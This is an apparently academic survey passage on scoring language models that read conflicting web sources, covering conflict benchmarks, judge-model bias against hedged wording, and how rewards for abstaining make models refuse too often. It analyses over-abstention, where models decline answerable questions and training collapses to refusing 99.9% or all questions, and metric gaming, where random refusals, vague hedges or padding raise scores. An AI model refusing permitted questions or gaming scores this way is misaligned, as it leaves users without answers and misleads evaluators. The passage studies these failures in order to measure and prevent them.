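*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConfRAG, which treats the third answer in the opening example differently. ConfRAG's answer key contains every position the retrieved pages take, true or not. A reader that lists A, B and C would get full marks, and one that leaves out C would lose points for incompleteness. Strict set match on RAMDocs gives the opposite result. ConfRAG therefore tests how well a reader reports a disagreement, while RAMDocs tests how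 well it separates valid answers from false ones.

The benchmark has 1,814 questions, some written by GPT-4o and others from existing datasets such as Natural Questions and Yahoo Answers. Each comes with an average of 9.58 web pages of about 2,000 words. For every page, GPT-4o extracted an answer and the reasons for it, then grouped pages with the same answer into clusters. Two people checked each example, and a third helped settle disagreements. Their agreement was 89.2%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. In 57.2% of the questions, at least two clusters contradict each other. For example, when the question is whether to avoid dairy when you have a cold, some pages say milk increases mucus and others say it soothes the throat.

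The model receives five of the pages and has three tasks:

- Answer clustering: group the pages that give the same answer.
- Answer coverage: state the answer that each group supports.
- Reason coverage: give the reasons behind each answer.

The clustering score, normalized mutual information, is 1 if the model's groups match the key exactly and 0 if they carry no information about it. Because there are so few pages, one misplaced page lowers the score a lot. If the key puts three pages in one group and two in the other, moving one page from the larger group to the smaller one lowers the score from 1 to 0.43. A grouping that omits a page or uses it twice scores 0.

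For answer coverage, a program looks for matches between the model's answers and the key:

answer coverage = matched answers ÷ √(answers given × answers in the key)

This is the geometric mean of precision and recall, so it behaves much like F1. If the key is A and B, "A" scores 0.71 and "A, B and C" scores 0.82. Reason coverage applies the same formula to the reasons for each matched answer. An unmatched answer gets no credit for its reasons.

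| | Answer clustering | Answer coverage | Reason coverage | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.133 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.370 | 0.452 | 0.151 | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | 0.331 | 0.105 | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.161 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.147 | 0.312 | 0.083 | 30.8% |
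| People (150 questions) | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 100% |

People did best on all three tasks. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models, none newer than early 2025, have trouble reasoning about conflicting evidence and that formatting mistakes are not the main cause. In their clustering results, though, formatting seems to matter a good deal. GPT-4.1 gave invalid groupings for 23.7% of the questions, and each of these scored 0. It therefore averaged about 0.61 on the rest, much closer to the human score of 0.69, although those questions may have been easier.

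The coverage scores have a different weakness because they depend on keywords, and an answer matches if it contains any phrase on a short list. People who had read the pages reached only 0.51, so many reasonable answers probably failed to match because of their wording. Keywords can also match the wrong answer. In a sample question about whether children are more susceptible to radiation from electronic devices, the keywords for "yes" are "children", "radiation" and "electronic devices". The sentence "Children are not more susceptible to radiation" would match "yes" because it contains two of them. A small difference in coverage between two models is therefore weak evidence that one understood the pages better.

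ConfRAG also gives the model the number of groups to form. Yuan and colleagues explain that without this number, a model could put all the pages into one group or each page into its own. But a real search assistant has to work out how many positions its sources contain to decide whether to report a disagreement. Even with the number given, GPT-4.1's answer coverage fell from 0.48 with two groups to 0.32 with four.

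### Valid answers missing from the key

Set-based scores are only as accurate as the answer key, and answers missing from the key lower the scores of the most thorough readers most. Suppose the documents mention a third Michael Jordan, whose birth year D the annotators overlooked. The response "A, B and D" is entirely correct, but it gets an F1 of 0.8 and fails strict set match, just like the response with the false year.

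Answer keys can omit many valid answers. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) examines a system that answers questions about dated events from a database. Of the system's 406 answers marked wrong on the simple questions, 371 (91.4%) were correct but missing from the key, because the dataset kept only one of several valid answers. Benchmarks that accept sets of answers should have this problem less often, but Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) found it in one such benchmark in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*. Its questions ask for lists, such as all the action comedies from Taiwan in a collection of Wikipedia pages. Some model answers marked wrong were right, and some answers in the key had no clear support. They rechecked the answers to all the questions by hand and published a revised key.

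*Consensus or Conflict?* avoids part of the problem by measuring recall against the answer key but precision against the passages. A system therefore loses no precision for giving an answer that the annotators missed, as long as a passage supports it. This works when the task is to report what the sources claim. It would not work for RAMDocs, where the false year 1998 would also count as correct because a document supports it.

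Another remedy is to keep correcting the answer key. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* treats its labels as revisable because nobody could check every answer in such a large collection. A correction can raise some scores and lower others. If D is added to a key that listed only A and B, the F1 of "A, B and D" rises from 0.8 to 1, and the F1 of "A and B" falls from 1 to 0.8. The benchmark's maintainers therefore have to save old responses and regrade them.

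### No credit for a justified refusal

In the opening example, "I don't know" scores the same as the false answer C under both F1 and strict set match. As with plain accuracy, a reader therefore never scores lower by guessing than by abstaining. This is reasonable if the documents clearly support A and B, but not if the reader has good reason to doubt every answer.

The benchmarks above give such a reader no way to succeed. The single-prompt instructions for RAMDocs tell the model to reply "unknown" if there is no correct answer, but every question has at least one, so "unknown" is always wrong. ConfRAG requires a fixed number of answers and has no option to decline. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.), by contrast, counts some multi-answer responses as abstentions, so "A and B" could earn full marks as an answer in one benchmark and as an abstention in another.

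The simplest correction is to include questions with an empty answer key, for which only a refusal is right. The *ScalableRAG* instructions already require a response to say that the answer cannot be determined when the key is empty, and they count "insufficient evidence" as wrong otherwise. Researchers could make such questions from RAMDocs by removing every document that supports a valid answer. The remaining documents would have to be irrelevant or give different false answers, since a reader cannot be expected to detect a single well-written falsehood.

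### Reporting the score beside coverage

Single-answer benchmarks can already measure the quality of answers separately from how often a model answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reports the share of questions a model answers correctly, both out of all questions and out of those it attempts. F1 can be reported in the same two ways. Suppose three readers receive 100 questions like the one about Michael Jordan, each with two valid answers and one false one in the documents. Reader E always lists all three. Reader F gives both valid answers to 70 questions and declines the rest. Reader G always gives one valid answer.

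| | Coverage | F1 on answered questions | F1 on all questions | Responses with a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader E | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100 |
| Reader F | 70% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Reader G | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

F1 on all questions equals coverage times F1 on answered questions. Reader E scores highest of the three on this measure, although all its responses contain a false answer. The separate columns show what a user would get from each reader. The last column is needed because F1 alone doesn't show whether a reader lost points by omitting valid answers or by adding false ones.

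If the reader also gives a confidence score for each response, an evaluator can draw a risk-coverage curve by using 1 − F1 as the loss in El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition. Reader E has a selective risk of 0.2 at full coverage, and Reader F has a selective risk of 0 at 70% coverage. The curve is informative only if the confidence scores are informative, and many types of confidence score work less well on questions with several valid answers.

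A threshold can also apply to each answer separately, so that the reader drops C but still gives A and B. One of Min and colleagues' baselines kept every candidate whose score passed a threshold. It reached an F1 of 37.1 on the development questions, against 39.7 for a single model trained to write the whole list. With a per-answer threshold, the reader declines only when no candidate passes, so raising the threshold shortens the lists before it reduces coverage. An evaluator should therefore report precision and recall at each threshold as well as the share of questions answered.

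## Scoring whether prose admits the disagreement

A grader can compare a list of answers with a key, but a paragraph needs a different test because it may support every claim with some document and still not mention that other documents deny it. In September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked the search assistant Perplexity, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It retrieved documents with differing views, then replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone, without mentioning exceptions such as severe allergies. Earlier metrics would miss this omission. FActScore, for example, treats the documents as a single source, so a claim passes if any one of them supports it.

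### Counting contested claims

Their metric, *ConflictScore*, published in June 2026, keeps the documents apart. A language model first splits the response into claims, which are short factual statements. It then compares each claim with each document separately and chooses "supports", "contradicts" or "irrelevant". A claim is contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores summarise the labels:

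CS-C = contested claims ÷ all claims

CS-R = average over claims of [contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Lower is better for both. Suppose a reader receives five documents about fasting and diabetes and writes a response with four claims:

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Irrelevant | Contested? | Share contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasting helps people with diabetes lose weight | 3 | 0 | 2 | No | 0 |
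| It lowers their need for insulin | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes | 0.33 |
| It is safe for them | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.75 |
| It cures the disease | 0 | 2 | 3 | No | 1 |

Two of the four claims are contested, so CS-C is 0.5. CS-R is the average of the last column, 0.52.

The last claim is the worst of the four, but CS-C ignores it because no document supports it. If one of the irrelevant documents had claimed a cure, CS-C would rise to 0.75 and CS-R would fall to 0.44. An evaluator therefore needs both scores, along with the share of claims that have no support.

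### Testing the labels on ConflictBench

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from existing datasets to test whether a model can recognise contested claims. Each of its 2,293 items has one claim and several documents, and the model must decide whether the documents conflict over the claim. Overall F1 was 0.939 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.937 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.933 for GPT-5.4 mini. The table gives the results for Gemini.

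| Source of the items | With conflict | Without conflict | F1 | Conflicts recognised | Non-conflicts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraQA (altered passages) | 424 | 374 | 0.951 | 90.6% | 100% |
| MacNoise, Natural Questions (altered passages) | 94 | 105 | 0.917 | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| MacNoise, TriviaQA (altered passages) | 116 | 95 | 0.944 | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| AmbigDocs (shared names) | 291 | 360 | 0.914 | 84.2% | 100% |
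| ConflictingQA (controversial questions) | 355 | 79 | 0.949 | 93.5% | 83.5% |

The items without a conflict in the first four rows are easy to classify. Each combines a document that supports the claim with two random documents from other questions, so the model only has to identify the random ones as irrelevant. ConflictingQA is closer to real use because its documents are web pages about the disputed question. On its items without a conflict, Gemini wrongly reported one 16.5% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 29% of the time. The F1 of 0.949 is only slightly above the 0.90 that a program would get on the same items by always answering "conflict".

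Liu, Halfaker and colleagues examined 50 of Gemini's errors, about a third of the total. In 28 of them, the mistake was in the dataset's label, often because the answer had changed over time. Another 11 involved documents that contradict themselves. One page says that cats may understand human emotions, then concludes that there is no scientific evidence for it. Its label was "supports", and the model chose "contradicts". Of the remaining errors, six were mistakes of inference and five were confusions between people or things with similar names. The true accuracy is therefore probably higher than the reported 93.5%, but by an unknown amount, because nobody rechecked the items that the model got "right".

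ConflictBench supplies ready-made claims, so it doesn't test the first step, which is splitting a response into claims. It also has no human judgements of whether a whole response admits a disagreement, which is what the scores are supposed to measure.

### Why prompts for balance barely changed the scores

The first step matters a good deal in the paper's comparison of three reader models. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues took 100 ConflictingQA items with conflicting documents and asked each model for a three-paragraph report, using three different prompts. The first prompt didn't mention disagreement. The second asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives. The third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and avoiding definite claims unless the documents agreed. Each table cell shows CS-C, then CS-R.

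| Model | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.513 / 0.146 | 0.504 / 0.142 | 0.502 / 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.527 / 0.152 | 0.510 / 0.145 | 0.512 / 0.146 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.539 / 0.171 | 0.520 / 0.164 | 0.558 / 0.185 |

About half of the claims were contested regardless of the prompt, and the detailed rules made Qwen3's scores slightly worse. Models may keep committing to one side even when told not to. Another possible explanation, which Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suggest, is that the detailed rules may lead a model to write "A reports X; B reports Y", which the metric splits into two one-sided claims.

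A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose three documents recommend fasting for people with diabetes and two advise against it.

| Response | How the model splits it | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fasting is recommended" | One claim | 1 | 0.4 |
| "Some sources recommend fasting and others advise against it" | One claim | 0 | 0 |
| The same two-sided sentence | Two claims, one for each side | 1 | 0.5 |

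The fair summary scores either perfectly or worse than the one-sided answer, depending only on the split. The flat results in the comparison are therefore weak evidence that prompts don't help. Scoring some reports that people consider balanced would be a useful check, since nobody knows how low a good report can score on these documents.

### Feeding the conflicts back to the model

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues also used the metric to correct answers. They tested this on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered using ten Google results. If the metric found a conflict over the model's answer, they gave the model the conflicting evidence and had it answer again. A control prompt only told the model to watch for contradictions.

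| Model | Search results only | Control prompt | Second answer after conflict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

The feedback improved every model by only about one or two points over the control. On questions with a detected conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 answers and made eight right ones wrong. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, because the control prompt allowed only one.

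On a question about chewing gum in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, then switched to a wrong answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal too. *ConflictScore* gives every document the same weight, so it can detect a dispute but not determine which source is right. The experiment also gave models no option to abstain or present both sides. It shows that information about conflicts can help a model choose an answer, but it does not show that prose with a lower score is more candid.

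### Vague hedges, refusals and omissions

Under the partial-support rule, a document supports a claim if it supports any part of it, so an obvious way to score well is to make vague claims. The labelling prompt gives the example that coffee can improve alertness but may also disturb sleep, which a page supports even if it mentions only one of these effects. The rule is meant to reward responses that acknowledge both sides, and it does so when the claim isn't split up. But every document would probably also support "Fasting can affect people with diabetes in different ways", which would then get perfect scores of 0 despite giving the user almost no information.

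The paper tests this rule by removing partial support from the prompt and labelling 100 ConflictBench items again. F1 was 0.938 with partial support and 0.945 without it, a difference of one item, so the rule does little harm to conflict detection. The test is weak evidence about vague hedges, because most claims in ConflictBench make one plain statement. A better test would score the same response written as a one-sided answer, a specific two-sided answer and a vague hedge, and check whether people prefer the lowest-scoring version.

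A refusal such as "I don't know" contains no claim about the subject, so both formulas divide by zero, and the paper sets no rule for this case. If an evaluator's software records 0, a reader that refuses every question gets a perfect score. Other graders have to make a similar choice. For example, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the judge to record an empty assertion and the maximum decisiveness score when a response evades the question. It would be safer to leave refusals out of the average and report their number beside it.

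A reader can also lower its scores by avoiding the disputed subject or by padding. If the response about fasting had four more claims that nobody disputes, CS-C would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 without any change to the original four. An evaluator should therefore report, beside CS-C and CS-R:

- the share of questions that the reader answers
- the average number of claims in an answer
- the share of the documents' positions that the answer states, using a set-based recall score

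The last of these exposes the vague hedge, which states none of the positions, as well as the response that avoids the dispute.

### Judging the whole response

*WikiContradict*, an earlier benchmark, grades each response as a whole instead of splitting it. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) collected passages that Wikipedia's editors had marked as inconsistent and wrote 253 questions, each paired with two contradictory passages. A response is correct only if it gives both answers, makes clear that they conflict and does not favour either. It is partially correct if it gives only one answer, or gives both but prefers one. It is incorrect if it combines the two answers as if both could be true.

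People graded five models' responses to 48 of the questions. The table shows the share of fully correct responses. The last column shows how a judge model, Llama 3 70B, graded the responses in the column before it.

| Model | Plain prompt, human grades | Told to consider conflicts, human grades | Told to consider conflicts, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% | 16.7% |
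| Llama 2 70B | 4.2% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 10.4% | 8.3% |

Changing the prompt made a large difference here, unlike in the *ConflictScore* comparison. The models and tasks differ too much to isolate the reason, but grading the whole response at least avoids penalizing a fair summary for being split in two. Most of Llama 3 70B's gain came from explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. It reached only 17.6% on contradictions that require a step of reasoning. In one such case, one passage gives the number of *Lusitania* survivors, and the other gives only how many were aboard and how many died.

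The main test contains no questions with consistent passages, so a model that always reported a conflict would not lose points for it. In a side experiment, Hou and colleagues asked the models to look for contradictions, and GPT-4 Turbo found about 88% of them. After the researchers edited the passages to agree, it labelled only 44% of the pairs as consistent and wrongly reported conflicts in the rest.

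The judge model was right about 85% of the time, but most of its mistakes were in grading Mistral. Mistral often gave both answers and then explained why one was wrong, which people graded as partially correct but the judge tended to accept. On the full set of 253 questions, which only the judge graded, Mistral came first with 50.6%, ahead of Llama 3 70B with 45.8%, although Llama 3 had scored twice as high as Mistral in the human grades.

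*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scheme that requires more than an acknowledgement. A judge checks the response and its citations in a fixed order, first for a relevant citation, then for several sources, then for whether those sources are independent. If the sources conflict, the response must acknowledge the conflict, attribute each view to its source, and weigh the sources' authority and date. Grading stops at the first failure. A vague hedge would fail because it doesn't attribute the views. A refusal would presumably get the lowest grade because it lacks a cited claim, the opposite of what *ConflictScore* might give it.

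Zhao and colleagues applied the scheme to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had already passed a correctness check. Of these, 32 (12.5%) ignored a conflict among their sources. Another 112 failed an earlier step of the scheme, so the rate among the 144 answers checked for conflict was 22%.

These detailed judgements are hard for many models. On a test set of 1,160 responses, open-weight models without special training gave exactly the right grade 22% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. Letting the models think for longer improved some judges and made others worse. A small model can judge well if it is trained for the task, as one with 4 billion parameters reached 83.9%.

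### ConflictRAG's composite score

*ConflictRAG*, a system that detects conflicts before it answers, comes with a score that mixes several goals:

CARS = 0.35 × correctness + 0.25 × conflict detection + 0.25 × resolution + 0.15 × source fidelity

Conflict detection is measured by F1 score, and a judge model rates how appropriately the system resolved each conflict. On one benchmark, *ConflictRAG* answered 68.9% of questions correctly and the best competing system answered 63.1%, but their composite scores were 0.705 and 0.435. The extra correct answers account for only 0.02 of the 0.27 gap, and nearly all the rest comes from parts of the score that measure conflict handling and use of sources.

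The paper acknowledges that the composite favours systems with an explicit conflict module and recommends using the composite only for diagnosis. A reader that described the disagreement well in ordinary prose but had no separate detector could lose much of the credit. The composite's four parts are more informative separately.

Presentation also affected the correctness score. When the researchers removed the conflict notes from the system's answers, the score given by the judge, GPT-4o, fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85% of 200 responses, with a kappa of 0.74.

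### How judge models treat hedged wording

All these methods rely on a language model to assess hedged text fairly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. The judges had a reference answer and only needed to decide whether the response was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their original form and 73.7% with the hedges. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, but Llama 3 70B's fell by only three points and GPT-4 Turbo's rose by two. Human graders' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% on a sample of plain answers to 87.0% on hedged ones.

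The bias can reverse a ranking. In the same study, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, the figure fell to 22.8%. A benchmark with such a judge would push developers towards readers that sound confident.

These judges are old, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) still found that confident wording had an effect. With an ordinary judging prompt, making one candidate answer more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points. The most resistant prompting method kept the shift to 2 points or less, so evaluators can remove most of the problem by changing how they instruct the judge.

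*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested how firmly nine more recent models stick to their verdicts, including on whether responses to political prompts were hedged. When repeatedly told that three independent reviewers disagreed, the judges changed 54% of their yes-or-no verdicts on average. Under several kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its verdicts and Claude 4.6 Sonnet only 12.5%. The test favoured difficult items, and judges aren't normally challenged this way in benchmarks. Across all the tasks, repeating the request or changing trivial details altered just 2 to 9% of verdicts, but a judge may give the same verdict twice without having strong grounds for it.

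Judges do better when they only have to decide whether a model abstained. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks, gave its judge detailed guidelines for each type of situation. The judge's labels differed from the human majority's on only four of 200 responses, and in all four, only the judge labeled the response an abstention. Xie and colleagues found lower agreement, 84 of 100, for GPT-4o mini on unanswerable questions. In ten of the 16 disagreements, again only the judge labeled the response an abstention, but the sample is too small to establish a bias.

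*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) averages the ratings of several judge models to score how confident a sentence sounds. Averaging reduces the effect of individual judges' biases, but not of a bias against hedging that they share. An evaluator can measure this shared bias directly by giving the judges the same answers with and without hedges, and having people grade a sample of both. The sample should include responses from every reader model in the comparison, because an error confined to one reader's style, as with Mistral, may not show up in an overall agreement rate.

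## How rewards for abstaining lead to refusing too often

A score that gives credit for abstaining can overrate a model that simply abstains more often. If the score is also used as a training reward, training can make the model refuse more often, in the worst case until it answers nothing.

### A score that random refusals improve

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compare ways of teaching models to abstain using a reliability score called Rely. If T, U and F are the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, declines and answers wrongly, then

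Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + UT

The formula seems to balance two goals, since errors weigh more when the model answers a lot and right answers weigh more when it abstains a lot. But the three shares add up to 1, so 1 − F equals T + U, and the formula simplifies:

Rely = (1 − U)(T + U) + UT = T + U(1 − U)

Abstentions therefore add U(1 − U) to the score, no matter which questions the model abstains on. This bonus is 0 for a model that never or always abstains, and peaks at 0.25 for one that abstains on half of the questions.

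Suppose a reader answers every question and gets 40% right, scoring 0.40. If it instead declines half of the questions at random, it keeps half of its right answers and earns the full bonus, scoring 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. Any reader below 50% accuracy gains from declining half at random. This reader would do even better by declining 30% at random, which would score 0.49. In general, a reader with accuracy a does best by declining a random share of (1 − a) ÷ 2, which raises the score of every reader that makes any errors.

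A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and one more abstention earns 1 − 2U, where U is the fraction of questions the reader has declined so far. The first abstention therefore earns as much as a right answer, so the reader can withhold an answer it has correct without lowering its score. Once the reader has declined more than half of the questions, an abstention earns less than 0, so replacing even a wrong answer with "I don't know" lowers the score.

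Other summaries don't have this flaw. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, where precision is the share of given answers that are right. This score, RA-F1, equals 2T ÷ (2 − U). Random refusals always lower it, and the reader with 40% accuracy would drop to 0.27 if it declined half of the questions at random.

### Over-abstention in LIT-RAGBench

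Over-abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered from its documents. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured it in *LIT-RAGBench* with 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people, which a model cannot answer from memory. Each question comes with passages that contain the answer, mixed with passages that do not. To test justified abstention, they removed the useful passages from the same 54 questions and edited six more questions to make the evidence contradictory or incomplete. They tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in Japanese and English. The table shows how often four of the models handled the unanswerable questions correctly and how often they wrongly declined the answerable ones.

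| Model | Unanswerable, correct: Japanese | Unanswerable, correct: English | Answerable, declined: Japanese | Answerable, declined: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% | 86.7% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best abstention score of all 15 models and the highest average rate of over-abstention. In English, it handled two more unanswerable questions correctly than GPT-5 did, but wrongly declined 15 more answerable ones.

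Models can abstain too often for reasons other than caution. Llama 3.1 8B declined a fifth of the questions it should have answered, yet failed on 40% of the unanswerable ones in Japanese. Itai and colleagues suggest that weaker models abstain because they cannot work out the answer from the passages.

Only three questions have contradictory evidence, so although Claude Sonnet 4 got all three right, the benchmark says almost nothing about conflict between documents.

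### The ternary reward

Training can also make a model refuse too often. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a grader assigns each a reward, and the training program makes highly rewarded responses more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ternary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets the error penalty L to 1, for which Chow's rule gives a threshold of 50%.

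They apply the reward with a common method called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the program gives each an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention. A binary reward gives −1 to both, so training favors neither. The ternary reward gives the abstention the higher advantage.

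Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both tested the ternary reward on Natural Questions without documents, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, another question-answering benchmark, while Gao and colleagues trained theirs on Natural Questions. The binary reward gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Each cell shows the percentages of questions that the model got right, declined to answer and got wrong.

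| Study | Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | None | 43.9 / 6.9 / 49.2 | 27.7 / 12.2 / 60.1 |
| Wei and colleagues | Ternary reward | 43.8 / 25.3 / 30.9 | 23.5 / 51.5 / 25.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | Binary reward | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Ternary reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
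| Gao and colleagues | KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

In the first study, the ternary reward removed more than a third of Llama's errors with almost no loss of right answers. With retrieved documents, it raised Llama's right answers from 44.9% to 53.7% and halved its errors. In the second study, the same reward led Qwen to decline 83% of the questions and cut its right answers by half.

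KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, has the highest Rely score for both models. For Llama it scores 66.8, against 59.8 for the ternary reward and 56.3 for the binary one. But the binary-trained Llama could reach 61.1, more than the ternary reward achieves, just by declining 22% of questions at random. Compared with the ternary reward, KARL gives Llama 7.8 points more right answers but also 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if L is below 1.5.

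Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, using Llama with retrieved documents on CRAG. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but also cut right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. Most of the additional abstentions therefore replaced answers that would have been right.

### How groups of responses teach a model to refuse

Gao and colleagues found that the ternary reward can make a model abstain on every question. Accuracy on Natural Questions dropped early in training, and with a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the abstention rate quickly reached 100%. They attribute this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, which were the most common of the groups that the model could learn about abstaining from.

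In a group of eight responses with seven errors and one abstention, the average reward is −0.875, so the abstention is above average and every error is below it. After division by the standard deviation, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 and each error −0.38. The same happens in any group of this type, as long as an abstention earns more than an error. If a right answer replaces one of the errors, the average rises to −0.625. The abstention still has a positive advantage, though a smaller one than the right answer.

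The model should learn to abstain on questions it cannot answer. Early in training, however, most groups of responses push it towards abstaining, and it also starts to abstain on questions that it could answer or could learn to answer. Once all eight responses in a group are abstentions, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning.

Even a small credit for abstaining can teach a model to refuse too often. Zhang and colleagues trained search agents, which are models that decide what to look up and when to answer. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for an abstention. At those rewards, an agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right. Training with no credit for abstaining produced an agent that got 49.3% of the questions right, but training with the 0.05 credit produced one that declined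 to answer 99.9% of them.

Such a small credit has a large effect because of the division by the standard deviation. In a group with seven errors at 0 and one abstention at 0.05, the abstention again has an advantage of 2.65. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) prove in *EchoSpec* that if k of G responses are abstentions and the rest are wrong, each abstention has an advantage of √((G − k) ÷ k), whatever the penalty. When they trained with L = 0.1, which corresponds to a threshold of 9%, abstention on answerable questions reached 61 to 79% within 50 steps.

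When they subtracted the average but skipped the division, the size of the penalty mattered again. Raising L from 0 to 0.2 then increased abstention on questions without evidence from 31.3% to 44.9%, while accuracy on intact questions fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

### Why the pull towards the original model disappears

Developers often also add a penalty to stop such drift. The penalty, based on a measure called KL divergence, grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of the original. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions the penalty's corrective effect fades exactly when it is needed.

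Let P be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v = ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) be the internal number that sets it. Let m be the expected score for answering, p(1 + L) − L. Training then pushes v by

push = P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the original model's value and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The m in the brackets is the reward signal, and the rest is the pull towards the original model. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which shrinks to almost nothing as P approaches zero.

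The table shows this calculation for a question that the model would get right 90% of the time, assuming that L = 1 and that the original model answered the question with a probability of 88%. The actual pull is the last column multiplied by β, which is usually 0.05 or less.

| Probability of answering | P(1 − P) | Reward signal | Pull towards the original, before multiplying by β |
|---|---|---|---|
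| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0079 | 0.065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 0.0011 |

Both forces still push towards answering, but a model that answers once in 10,000 attempts almost never earns the reward that would reinforce answering. The pull back towards the original model has also weakened, because P(1 − P) has shrunk much faster than the distance from that model has grown.

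The formula alone does not explain why a question with a positive m would reach such a low probability. If every question had its own v, training would settle close to Chow's rule and this would not happen. But in a language model, questions share parameters. If answering loses points on most of them, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it knows.

### Why the average reward keeps rising

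Suppose a model is 90% accurate on half of the questions and 20% accurate on the other half, with L = 4.5. Answering everything earns an average of −1.475 points per question, and refusing everything earns 0. The best policy, which answers only the first half, earns 0.225. As the model refuses more, its average reward rises towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

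Their collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below L ÷ (1 + L).
- Questions share a limited set of parameters that controls whether the model answers.
- The model can choose to abstain during training.

In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. In the example above, lowering L to 1 would prevent it, because answering everything would then earn 0.1 points per question.

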